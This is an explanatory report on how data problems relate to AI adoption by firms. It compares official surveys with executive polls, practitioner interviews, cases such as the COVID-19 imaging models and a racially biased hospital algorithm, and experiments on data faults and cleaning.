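AI use rose from 5.4 percent of firms during the first supplement's period to 18 percent, but some of the increase comes from a change in the question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks about AI in any business function.

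Nationally, 61.6 percent of the firms without AI called it inapplicable, down from 80.9 percent. That figure comes from an analysis by the office-space company WeWork, which Poets&Quants for Undergrads reported in a news roundup, *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* (2026). After two years of chatbots, more firms may be able to think of a use for AI, but the U.S. Census Bureau also changed which firms it asked for reasons. In the first supplement, the published reasons came only from firms that answered "no" when asked if they expected to use AI. On the later form, the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), firms that answered "do not know" also had to give reasons.

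Including firms that were unsure about using AI could lower the published share a great deal. In the second supplement, 56.2 percent of firms did not plan to use AI and 22.2 percent were unsure, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. If the published figure covers both groups, unsure firms make up about 28 percent of the firms in it. Suppose 80.9 percent of the firms with no plans still called AI inapplicable, as before. The overall share would then fall to 61.6 percent if only about 13 percent of the unsure firms called it inapplicable. That rate is low but not absurd, because a firm that thinks AI has nothing to do with its business is unlikely to be unsure about using it.

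The order of the answers may also have affected the results. A draft of the first supplement's question, available on omb.report, lists "not applicable" first and lack of required data third. On the 2025 form they are tenth and seventh. Respondents tend to favour the answers they read first, so if the Bureau kept the draft's order, the 80.9 percent for "not applicable" was probably somewhat too high. The 2.2 percent for lack of data would then be low even though that answer was near the top of the list.

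Canada's figures support the idea that question wording accounts for part of the American change. Statistics Canada (2025) found that two-thirds of businesses in the third quarter of 2025 had no plans to use AI in the next 12 months. Of these, 78.1 percent considered AI irrelevant to their goods or services, 11.3 percent lacked knowledge of it, and 8.1 percent cited privacy and security. These shares are close to the American figures of two years earlier. Statistics Canada asked about goods and services, much as the Census Bureau used to, and counted uncertain firms separately.

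Smith gives no North Carolina figure for lack of data or concerns about bias, and calls perceived relevance the main barrier. Every other specific reason Smith reports is two to three times as common as it was nationally in the first supplement, and the state's firms closely resemble firms nationwide in their use of AI. If lack of data had grown as fast as privacy concerns, the fastest-growing of these reasons, it would now be at around 7 percent, level with cost and far below lack of knowledge.

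The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* also found that the most common barriers for British firms were the lack of an identified need and limited AI skills.

### European firms that considered AI and decided against it

Eurostat's percentages are much higher because they cover firms that considered using AI but decided against it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, gives the 2025 figures from Eurostat's database. Of these firms, 70.31 percent said they lacked the relevant expertise, 53.61 percent were unclear about the legal consequences, and 52.72 percent worried about violating data protection and privacy rules. The statistics exclude firms with fewer than ten employees.

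These shares add up to well over 100 percent, so firms evidently gave several answers, and the 70.31 percent includes every firm that cited a lack of expertise, whether or not it was the main reason. The percentage covers only firms that had considered AI and decided against it. If 11 in every 100 firms had done so, fewer than 8 of the 100 would have cited expertise. The rest would include firms that use AI, firms that have expertise, and many that never considered AI. The Census Bureau asks this last group its question too, and they are the firms most likely to answer "not applicable".

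Eurostat's list of reasons includes difficulties with the availability or quality of data. This is closer to executives' complaint than the Census Bureau's "lack of required data", although it still combines having too little data with having bad data. In the 15 countries studied by Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, legal uncertainty and worries about data security and privacy ranked second among the obstacles in 2025, and data problems ranked lower. A headline about European firms and "data concerns" can leave unclear whether firms are afraid to use their customer records or have records full of mistakes.

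The choice of denominator also affects trends. Among firms that had considered AI, the share citing lack of expertise fell slightly between 2024 and 2025, from 70.89 to 70.31 percent. Cette and colleagues express each obstacle as a share of all surveyed firms, and by that measure lack of expertise grew more than any other obstacle between 2021 and 2025. These findings can both be true if more firms have been considering AI, because the number reporting an obstacle can then rise even when firms that consider AI are no more likely to report it than before.

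### Whether the complaints go with lower adoption

Cette and colleagues tested whether industries and countries where more firms complain of obstacles to AI also use less of it, which a list of reasons alone can't show. They used Eurostat's figures for 24 industries in 15 EU countries, for 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each of their 1,400 observations covers one industry in one country in one year, such as Italian construction in 2024. It includes the share of firms using various types of AI and the share giving each of eight reasons for not using it.

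One analysis sorts the obstacles to AI adoption into cost, "personal" obstacles and "mismatch" obstacles. Personal obstacles are concerns about privacy, ethics and the law. Mismatch obstacles are poor availability of data, lack of expertise, incompatibility with existing equipment, and the view that AI is not useful for the business. The last group reflects the idea that a new technology benefits a firm only if it fits with what the firm already has.

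The four mismatch reasons tend to be common in the same places, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. So Cette and colleagues combined them into a single score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several measures that preserves as much of their variation as possible. The score preserved 67 percent. An industry can have a high score even if its data are excellent, if enough of its firms lack specialists or see no use for AI.

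They then estimated how each obstacle was related to adoption, after allowing for staff training, management, regulation, the age of the workforce, and anything that stays constant for a country, an industry or a year. They gave all results in standard deviations, which measure how widely a figure varies. Where the mismatch score was one standard deviation higher, the share of firms using at least three types of AI was 0.12 standard deviations lower. Cost and personal obstacles had almost no association of their own with adoption.

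When Cette and colleagues replaced the score with its four components, the association for data availability was only −0.016, with a standard error of 0.039. That estimate is compatible with anything from about −0.09 to +0.06, including no association, so the result for the combined score isn't proof that poor data holds back AI in Europe. The estimates for expertise (−0.071) and incompatibility (−0.063) were larger, but they could also have arisen by chance.

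Each of the four obstacles did have a clear negative association with adoption when it was the only one in the calculation. This happens when measures overlap so much that the calculation can't separate them. In an industry where firms have neither specialists nor suitable data, any one obstacle can be a proxy for the others. The study therefore gives some support to the broad claim that firms need AI to fit their people, equipment and records, but it can't show how much of the association is due to the records.

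Its other results suggest that staff skills matter. A score for staff training and expertise in information technology had an association of −0.27 with the share of firms using no AI. For all eight obstacles combined, the association was 0.12. Cette and colleagues also included website ownership in a score for digital access, partly because websites supply sales data that AI can use. That score had no clear association with adoption, but it is a poor measure of data because it also covers fast internet and staff with internet access.

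The association with mismatch is recent. It was −0.27 in 2025 alone but close to zero for the average of the earlier years, when cost and personal obstacles mattered instead. Cette and colleagues interpret this as a natural progression in which firms first worry about the price and the law, and once past those concerns, discover whether they have the skills, data and systems to make AI useful. This would fit the pattern in the executive polls, where firms that already use AI complain about their data. But each comparison rests on only 350 observations, and Eurostat added generative AI to the list of technologies in 2025, so the change over time is less certain than the overall result.

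#### Which way the cause runs

Even a clear association would not show that fixing the obstacles would raise adoption. Cette and colleagues warn that the cause may run the other way, because wider use of AI could create shortages of skilled people and so change how firms perceive the obstacles. If firms in one industry hire all the local specialists, the remaining firms will report a lack of expertise because AI has spread. Reported obstacles and adoption would then rise together, which would make the obstacles look less harmful than they are.

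The way Eurostat phrases the reasons could have the opposite effect. They are reasons for not using AI, so a firm that uses it cannot give one. Suppose that 20 of the 100 firms in one industry use AI, that 60 of the 100 in another do, and that a quarter of the non-users in each have trouble with data. Those non-users make up 20 percent of all firms in the first industry and 10 percent in the second. The industry with more AI appears to have half the data trouble, although the trouble is equally common among non-users in both. This effect may explain some of the negative association in the study.

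Cette and colleagues tried to deal with reverse causation by replacing each country's obstacles with the average for other countries. AI use among Danish retailers, for example, should not affect which obstacles Spanish retailers report. The results did not change. The method helps less if the same developments affect an industry across Europe. New retail software could change both adoption and reported obstacles in Denmark and Spain in the same year. Cette and colleagues say their methods probably reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

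A better method is to measure firms' data first and then see which firms adopt AI. Lo Turco and Sterlacchini did something similar in a 2026 study of French firms, cited in the literature review *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026). They measured firms' characteristics in 2018 and looked at which firms used AI for the first time in 2020. Collecting customer information through a website predicted adoption, as did data security systems and training in information technology.

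Since the data collection came first, AI use can't have caused it. This is the best evidence in the official statistics that having data helps firms start using AI. But a firm that collected customer information through its website in 2018 was probably well run and keen on technology, and might have adopted AI anyway. The measure also doesn't show whether the data were accurate or complete. And in 2020, before ChatGPT, firms that wanted to use AI had to train a model on their own records more often than they do now.

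### Why the official and executive surveys disagree

In the executive polls, about 40 to 60 percent of managers name data as an obstacle when they can choose several. The figure in the Census Bureau's first supplement was 2.2 percent, a difference that could arise even if every respondent answered accurately.

Official surveys and executive polls differ mainly because they question different firms. The 2.2 percent in Bonney and colleagues' 2024 figures describes firms that did not expect to use AI. Of these, 95.5 percent were not using it at the time either, and only 1 percent were current users planning to stop. The executive polls mostly question users about their difficulties. Imagine an economy of 1,000 firms, of which 200 use AI and 800 do not. Sixteen of the non-users lack the data they would need, and 100 of the users have serious trouble with theirs. A survey of the non-users would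 find that data are a barrier for 2 percent, while a poll of the users would put the figure at 50 percent. Solving all the data problems would allow at most 16 firms to start using AI and 100 to make better use of it.

These numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible, so the executive polls are better for learning what slows AI down inside firms that have it, and the official surveys for learning why most firms don't have it.

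Much of the difference between the surveys' respondents is in the size of their firms. In early May 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau found that 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with under 20 percent of firms with four or fewer. Among the very largest firms in information, professional services and finance, the figure reached 50 to 60 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Sponsors of executive polls look for respondents in these firms. Bonney and colleagues examined a 2023 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 55 percent of respondents' organisations used AI, over ten times the Census rate. About 15 percent of McKinsey's respondents worked in technology, media and telecommunications, while the nearest Census category has 2.6 percent of American jobs. Construction firms, which rarely use AI, seemed to be absent from the survey.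 The challenges that McKinsey's respondents cited most were strategy and the models and tools, not data.

Yet firm size alone can't explain the gap in complaints about data, because weighting the Census answers by employment raised the share citing lack of data by only 0.2 percentage points. Size seems to matter more through what firms do with AI. In the first supplement, the most common use among AI-using firms was marketing automation, at 28 percent, compared with 17 percent for data analytics. When firms were weighted by employment, data analytics came first at 33 percent and marketing automation fell to 11 percent. A small shop needs hardly any records of its own to use a tool that writes its advertisements, while a bank analysing ten years of transactions depends on how well its staff recorded them.

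Other answers from AI users fit this explanation. In the first supplement, only 8 percent of them had changed how they collected or managed data in order to use AI, while 21 percent had trained staff. Half had changed nothing. Either most of them already had good data or, more likely, they were using AI for tasks that depended little on their data. In the second supplement, 85 percent of the firms whose workers used generative AI reported using it for writing and editing, the most common task.

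The Census Bureau's form offers the answer "lack of required data", while the executive polls ask about data quality or reliability. A retailer with ten million customer records, two million of them duplicates, has a data quality problem but does not lack data. On the Bureau's form it could tick "other", or perhaps "AI is not a mature enough technology yet" if the duplicates had ruined an early trial, but no answer describes its problem. The 2.2 percent is therefore weak evidence about data quality, though it is much better evidence against the idea that firms avoid AI because they don't have enough data.

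"Concerns about bias", which 2.8 percent chose, is also ambiguous. It could refer to the firm's own unrepresentative records, or to a chatbot that someone else trained on internet text. A firm worried about the chatbot could not solve the problem by cleaning its own files.

Official surveys and executive polls also differ in who answers them. When the Census Bureau tested its AI questions on businesses, some respondents worked in accounting and did not know the company's technical plans. Firms whose respondents did not know whether the firm used AI had 49 employees on average, compared with 34 for users and 19 for non-users, and accounted for 23 percent of all employment. An accountant at a large company may not know about the data problems that its chief data officer reports in executive polls.

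Firms discover data problems late, because a firm learns that its records are unsuitable only after it has thought of a use for AI, found the records that use requires and tried them out. Most of the firms in the Census Bureau's table had no use in mind. In the British research, just over half of the organisations already using AI felt ready to extend it, while only a third of those planning to use it felt ready to begin. The researchers attributed the gap to limited skills and expertise. Some of the organisations planning to use AI will probably find problems with their data once they start, and will then appear in the executive polls as AI users who complain about data quality.

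## Interviews and case reports from AI projects

Researchers have interviewed the people who build AI systems, and examined some of the systems that went wrong, to learn how bad data ruins a project. Surveys reveal little about this, though they can measure how many managers complain about their data.

### Data cascades

The best-known interviews are from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). The researchers spoke to 53 practitioners, mostly engineers and founders of start-ups, between May and July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 in or on the United States, and 14 in or on East and West Africa. All were building systems whose mistakes could hurt people, such as models for detecting cancer, approving loans or spotting landslides.

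The Google researchers coined the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which a fault in the data causes more and more trouble later in a project. Ninety-two percent of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade, and 45 percent had experienced two or more. The researchers traced the cascades to four main causes.

| Cause | Share of practitioners | A case |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world differs from the training data | 54.7% | Weather shifted roadside cameras in India, and a model stopped detecting traffic violations |
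| Developers know too little about the field | 43.4% | A model predicted where poachers would strike from records that left out most attacks |
| The people collecting the data have other priorities | 32.1% | Field staff forgot to reset a GPS app, which then logged positions every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Organisations do not document their data | 20.8% | Collaborators changed the structure of a medical robotics data set, which cost the team four months of data |

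In the poaching case, the developers learned of the gap only after deploying the model, when patrollers told them its predicted locations were wrong. The patrols were already short of people, and if they had followed the model, they would have watched some areas too closely and left others unprotected.

A standard test would not have exposed this fault, because attacks missing from the records are also missing from the test set. Sambasivan and colleagues point out that such a test measures how well the model fits the data, and that developers have no standard measure of how well the data fit the world. This is the main reason the harm appears late. Harm caused by a change in the physical world took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after the system was in use.

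Some training data looked flawless but was unfit for its use. One group of developers used spotless images to train models to detect eye disease, and the models then failed in clinics because of small specks of dust. Cleaning data can be the wrong remedy for this problem, and a few teams instead deliberately added blurred or dirty images to their training sets.

Practitioners mostly knew that data mattered, but they had little reason to act on it. New models led to publications and jobs, while careful data work went unnoticed. The people who gathered the data often had even less to gain. A community health worker in India told one start-up founder that the pay was 3,000 rupees a month whether the records were good or not. In another Indian project, doctors cut 25 to 30 percent of their recordings short, and the developers had to explain why they couldn't use recordings of under ten minutes.

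About three-quarters of the practitioners had to collect data from scratch. Many felt unprepared for this, and some gave up on their AI projects as a result, before they had a model. This is direct evidence that a lack of suitable data can stop a project, though it comes from fields such as rural health and wildlife protection, where few records existed. Americans in the study could often start from satellite images or public data sets. Only two of the 16 Americans reported cascades caused by conflicting priorities, compared with eight of the 14 practitioners in Africa.

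The 92 percent figure counts people rather than projects, so a developer who encountered one cascade in ten projects counts as much as one who encountered ten. The researchers found their interviewees through developer groups, personal contacts and referrals, then questioned them about data for over an hour. Nearly anyone with several years in the job could recall a problem under those conditions. The interviews are good evidence of how cascades happen, but they cannot show what share of AI projects have them.

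### What changed with ready-made models

A firm that pays for access to a chatbot avoids most of the work that practitioners described in 2020. The data problems that matter to the firm are in the documents the model looks up and the notes it saves.

For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. Some worked with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own by using other software. Agents often store what they have learned for later use, and one data architect described a coding agent whose stored memory had become corrupted. It responded strangely until someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. Checking the firm's original files would not have revealed the problem, because nothing was wrong with them.

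Agents also make it harder to manage access. A senior AI manager in telecommunications said that staff had never been able to approve access requests by hand quickly enough, and certainly could not for agents. However, only three of the 16 practitioners discussed agent memory in depth, so these are early reports of a new kind of problem.

Nine of the interviewees worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, where companies still train their own models and the older problems persist. One of them said that severe crashes destroy the vehicle's recording equipment, so the worst crashes never enter the data. This interviewee estimated that a team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the 10 percent of crashes that account for 95 percent of fatal accidents. Collecting more data with the same equipment would not fill that gap.

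Car companies have also begun using models to check data, because they have too much for people to inspect. An engineer said that to check the labels on road markings in laser scans, the team trains a first model on all the labelled scans, then runs it over the same scans and looks for those where its output differs most from the label. A large difference often means that the label is wrong, so people correct those scans before the next round of training. The method finds errors that simple rules miss. Gopinath and colleagues call it circular, because if the people labelling the scans made the same mistake throughout, the model will have learned it too and its output will match the wrong labels.

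The other recent study, *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 185 people in teams that build machine-learning products in the EU. Recruitment began in November 2024, so the answers are older than the publication date suggests. When asked about their data quality challenges, 43 percent of respondents named missing values, 41 percent a lack of documentation, 37 percent privacy, 33 percent incorrect values and 30 percent bias.

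The 41 percent figure is especially useful because the executive polls hardly asked about unintelligible data. People who handle data complained about poor documentation almost as often as about missing values, and more often than about errors. This order is uncertain because the difference between documentation and missing values is well within the margin of error, and because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and asked them to forward the survey. The result still suggests that a good deal of what executives call poor "data quality" is poor documentation.

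For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and Britain at organisations that already relied on AI. Eleven had trouble keeping documentation up to date. To learn what a field meant, staff sent emails, made telephone calls and sometimes went to find the people who had collected the data. In the rush to adopt AI, some companies had skipped this step and built models on false assumptions about their data, and the models did not work.

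In the same study, a lead data scientist's team caught faults earlier by setting quality thresholds for incoming data and automatically flagging any batch that fell below them. The team also tracked the model's performance, but that took longer to reveal a mistake and did not show where it came from. This supports Sambasivan and colleagues' explanation for late discovery, and it suggests that some of the delay can be avoided with modest effort.

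The European survey also gives reason for caution about using complaints to measure how bad data is. Teams that took steps to represent all groups fairly were much more likely to report biased data than teams that did not (a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match). Wang and colleagues think that teams take such steps where the problem is most visible or severe. Teams may also find bias because they look for it, in which case a firm that reports none may not have looked.

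#### When the user never sees the data

People who use a ready-made model see its data problems only as bad answers. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten earlier studies of why organisations adopt AI, all of which identified the quality or availability of data as a factor. The researchers then interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and public services about why individual professionals use or avoid AI tools. The interviewees instead cited trust in their own experience, doubts about the model, fear of being held liable and the effect on their workload.

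Data quality still matters when a firm uses a ready-made model, but the supplier now has to find and fix some faults that would once have been the firm's own problem. A public health worker asked a model to explain vaccines to different communities, and for Black Americans it compared vaccines to a bulletproof vest. The stereotype probably came from the text the model learned from, which the worker could neither inspect nor clean. When the worker tried again later, the model no longer made that comparison.

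### Data among the causes of failure

For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. Such interviews are a good way to learn about causes but cannot produce a failure rate. Journalists nevertheless often cite the study for the claim that 80 percent of AI projects fail, and TechSpot, for instance, attributed the figure to it. The researchers were repeating other people's estimates, and their original wording, which *AI Apocalypse* quotes, begins "By some estimates".

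The most common cause of failure was that people misunderstood, or failed to explain, what problem the AI was meant to solve. Problems with data came second. Many organisations had collected their records to satisfy regulators or to keep a log, and the records lacked what a model needed. For example, an online shop may have stored every click but not which other products were on the screen. Its records show what customers chose but not what they turned down, so a model cannot learn their preferences properly.

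The ranking is less clear than it looks because the categories overlap. RAND's leadership failures include leaders being unprepared for the time and cost of acquiring, cleaning and exploring their organisation's data. RAND puts poor infrastructure, including the systems that manage data, in a separate category. If a director refuses to pay for cleaning the customer records and the model then fails, an engineer could reasonably blame the director, the records or the infrastructure.

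The choice of interviewees matters too. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that most were engineers without managerial duties, who may have been too ready to blame their bosses, while executives may be too reluctant to blame management. Still, the two groups agree that both problems are common. Shellshear, whose research on failed projects appears in UQ Business School's *Question the hype*, agrees too, and found that the two biggest causes of failure were a lack of demand for the project within the organisation and poor processes for getting the right data to the right place.

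None of these interviewees could rerun a failed project with better data. A project with a muddled goal and incomplete records might have failed even with complete records. Case studies can come closer to showing whether poor data caused a failure when researchers have access to the data or to a detailed description of them.

### COVID-19 models that learned the wrong difference

In 2020 hundreds of research teams trained models to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19 using chest radiographs and CT scans* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) reviews papers that appeared between January and early October 2020. The search found 2,212 studies, of which 415 passed a first screening and 62 met basic standards of quality. The reviewers examined those 62 in detail and concluded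 that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

Many of the flaws arose when teams assembled their data. Scans of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so developers took them from one source and scans of other patients from another. A widely used set of pneumonia scains came from children between one and five years old, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. A model trained on the two sets can score very well by learning to tell children from adults, which is useless in a hospital ward full of adults.

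Even where the patients were similar, the images could differ in ways unrelated to disease. Hospitals use different machines and settings, and public collections store images at different sizes and levels of compression. If most of the COVID-19 images come from one hospital, a model can learn to recognise the hospital rather than the disease. Because the test images have the same pattern, the model still scores well and the developer sees no sign of a problem.

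Roberts and colleagues also described "Frankenstein datasets", which people had assembled from other datasets and published under a new name. If one team combines collections A and B into C, and a second team then combines A with C, the second team has two copies of every image in A. When it divides the images at random, some will end up in both the training set and the test set, which inflates the test score. Some public collections also let anyone contribute scans without proof that the patient had the disease, so the labels were uncertain.

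These mistakes support the quality claim and count against the volume claim. Merging collections gave developers more images but also introduced the duplicates and the mismatched patients. However, the review does not show that better data alone would have produced useful models, because many of the papers had other weaknesses, such as too little testing on patients from other hospitals. It also does not show how often poor data ruin AI projects in general, since these teams were working unusually fast, in an emergency, on a disease with almost no existing records.

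### A biased algorithm that hospitals used

The COVID-19 models were not fit to use. In another medical case, the data made a system seriously biased, and hospitals used it anyway.

The problem was the choice of target. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), based on interviews with 15 data scientists in fields including education, describes how they often have to make do with data collected for another purpose. Bills are the most convenient data of this kind for American health insurers and hospitals.

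Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so health systems use software to pick the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used product at a large teaching hospital, using records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

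The algorithm used each patient's past insurance claims to predict how much their care would cost over the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3 percent for the programme and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile. Cost is a plausible substitute for need, since sick people usually cost more to treat. The bills were correct, and the algorithm, which did not use race, predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

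The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. The algorithm learned this pattern and gave Black patients lower scores, so they had to be sicker than white patients to reach the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that the Black patients were in worse health.

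Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated selecting patients by health. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation shows what equal treatment would require, but a hospital could not reach that share just by retraining the algorithm.

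They also tested a correction by training new models on the same kind of records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Changing the target nearly doubled their share without adding patients or cleaning the records.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients in that group had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

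This study comes much closer than any interview to showing what better data would have done, because the researchers could rerun the prediction with one thing changed. It also fits poorly with the claim that bad data keeps organizations from adopting AI. Health systems and insurers were applying algorithms of this type to an estimated 200 million Americans a year. A hospital that used one could have honestly told a pollster that it had adopted AI and had no trouble with its data. The biased data had not prevented adoption, and wide use meant that the bias affected more patients.

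One case cannot show how many other systems have a badly chosen target. Hospitals and suppliers also had little reason to look for the problem, because the algorithm worked well by the measure they had chosen.

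## Experiments that damage the data and measure the model

Obermeyer and colleagues showed the effect of the hospital's choice of target by training new models with only the target changed. Computer scientists run similar experiments with faults they create themselves. They make a data set as clean as they can, then add a measured amount of one fault, such as wrong labels in 10 percent of the rows. They train a model on the damaged version and compare its score with that of a model trained on the clean one, then repeat this with 20 percent, 30 percent and so on. Since nothing else changes, any drop in the score that is too large to be chance must come from the fault.

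*The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) reports the broadest experiment of this kind. The experiment used nine data sets and 15 algorithms, or methods of building a model, with five algorithms for each of three tasks. In classification, the model chooses a category, such as "left" or "stayed". In regression, it predicts a number, such as the price of a house. In clustering, it groups similar records without using labels. One data set describes 7,032 customers of a fictional telephone company, and the task is to predict which of them cancelled. Others cover loans from a German bank, house sales in Iowa and second-hand Volkswagens. A revised version with 19 algorithms has since appeared in a journal, according to the Hasso Plattner Institute's *Article published in the journal Information Systems* (2025).

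The researchers studied six faults, increased each in steps of about 10 percent, and ran every setting five times. The last three columns of the table give their own ratings of the effect on the models.

| Fault | How the researchers added it | Classification | Regression | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced values with a placeholder, such as −1 for an age | High | High | High |
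| Errors in the inputs | Swapped categories at random and added random amounts to numbers | High | High | High |
| Wrong labels | Did the same to the answers the model should learn | High | High | Low |
| Unequal classes | Made some answers much rarer than others | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Duplicates | Added exact copies of rows | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Inconsistent names | Gave one category several names, like "New York" and "NYC" | Low | Low | Low |

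Even the faults with a high rating did little harm in small amounts. When up to 20 percent of the training labels were wrong, most classification algorithms' F1 scores fell by no more than about 10 percent. (For each category, F1 combines the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's picks that are correct.) Models trained on data with less than 40 percent of the values missing were not significantly worse either. But once the share of correct labels fell to one divided by the number of categories (half, if there are two), the models did worse than someone guessing in proportion to how common each answer was.

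Some algorithms were much more fragile than others. On the German loans, slight errors in the inputs cut a small neural network's score by over 10 percent. The same network also scored lower when 5 percent of the data were duplicates, because the data set has just 1,000 records and copies give too much weight to a few customers. With more records, duplicates hardly mattered, and Budach and colleagues conclude that people working with tables can often skip removing exact copies.

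That advice has limits, because the researchers split each data set into training and test sets before adding the copies, so no copy of a training record could end up in the test set. In the COVID-19 collections, copies ended up in both the training and test sets and inflated the scores. The experiment also covered only exact copies, which are easy to find, and not duplicates such as a customer who appears once as Peter Clark and once as P. Clark.

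The faults were also artificial because the gaps fell at random, which is rare in real records. If a telephone company's bills go missing mostly when customers dispute them, a model could use the gaps to help predict who will leave. But if the company loses the records of all its most dissatisfied customers, the remaining ones are misleading, and the loss could do more damage than the same number of random gaps. Real gaps could therefore do more or less harm than those in the experiment. *QuAIL* (Sabella, Archetti and colleagues, 2026) tested both random damage and damage that depended on the values themselves, using 50 data sets. Its training method, which uses what is known about the quality of the data, helped most when data were scarce or the errors were systematic.

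### Clean training data and faulty inputs

Budach and colleagues ran the classification and regression experiments three times, damaging the training set alone, then the test set alone, then both. Damaging the test set's inputs imitates a common situation in which a team carefully prepares the training examples and then runs the model on a sales department's live records.

Of the three situations, missing values did the most harm when models were trained on complete records and tested on incomplete ones. Classification models trained this way lost accuracy faster than those trained on incomplete records, and ended up scoring lower than a model that always gives the most common answer. They did better when both sets had gaps. Regression models also handled gaps and input errors best when their training data contained them.

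Suppose, for example, that a telephone company's model estimates a customer's risk of leaving as 5 percent plus half a percentage point for every pound of the monthly bill. For a customer who pays £50, the estimate is 30 percent. If the bill is missing and the software records it as −1, the estimate drops to 4.5 percent, and nobody calls to try to keep the customer. If the software records it as −1,000, the estimate is minus 495 percent. The formula was right for every customer in the training set, but none of them had a negative bill. If some training records had contained −1, the training program would have had to find numbers for the formula that worked for those customers too.

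In the regression experiments, gaps in the data did the most harm to models that use simple sums like this one. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, can in principle check whether the bill is below zero and treat those customers separately, but it too needs such cases in its training data. New spellings cause a similar problem. Software usually gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the rows it applies to. If "Leeds (West)" first appears after training, its column contained only zeros during training, so the model has no basis for choosing its weight.

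Cleaning the training data without cleaning the live data can therefore backfire. Nevin (2025), in *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines*, tested this by fitting over 6,000 regression models with different cleaning steps before training and before testing. The mismatches made a meaningful difference to performance and sometimes improved it. This is a problem for a team that chooses its model by test score, because a change in the cleaning can change which model scores best.

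### Whether cleaning helps

Adding faults to clean data is precise but artificial. In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) instead collected 14 data sets that were already dirty, cleaned them with automatic tools, and checked whether seven types of model improved. They repeated the test on 20 random splits of the data for each combination of data set, tool and model, and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons.

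| Fault | Comparisons | Cleaning helped | No clear difference | Cleaning hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 294 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong labels | 182 | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers (extreme values) | 560 | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistent names | 56 | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 112 | 11% | 67% | 22% |

The faults rank in much the same order as in the Potsdam experiments, which is reassuring because one group added faults to the data and the other removed them. Missing values and wrong labels matter a good deal, and spelling and duplicates matter less. But cleaning helped in fewer than half of the comparisons for every type of fault.

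Data-cleaning tools rely on guesses, which are sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues compared two ways of handling missing values, filling them in and deleting the incomplete records. Filled-in values may be far from the true ones, and the model then performs worse than if it had been trained on fewer records. A program that inferred each missing value from the rest of the table did no better than entering an average. Duplicate-finding software often mistook different records for copies and deleted one, losing information. Tools that flagged duplicates more aggressively did more harm.

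The 47 percent figure for wrong labels overstates the benefit of cleaning because it combines two situations. When the researchers corrected the training labels and left the test set unchanged, the models improved in 19 percent of comparisons and got worse in 22 percent. When they corrected the test labels and left the model unchanged, the score rose in 75 percent. Correcting test labels helps a team find out how good its model is, but does not improve the model. Most of the label errors were also artificial. Only one data set, on clothing, had real ones, and automatic correction made the results worse in nine of its 14 comparisons.

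Correcting the clothing labels by hand produced a better model than the best automatic cleaning did. So did filling in missing values by hand in a data set on baby products. For inconsistent names, rules written by people worked no better than the automatic tool. These are only five data sets, but they suggest that human effort is worthwhile when somebody has to know the right answer, and that software is good enough for making spellings consistent.

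The effect also varied widely between data sets. Filling in missing values helped in 86 percent of comparisons on American census records but made no clear difference in 88 percent of those on Airbnb listings. Li and colleagues therefore recommend trying several cleaning methods and using a validation set to choose between them. Choosing this way removed the harm from cleaning outliers, but cleaning duplicates still made the model worse in three of eight cases.

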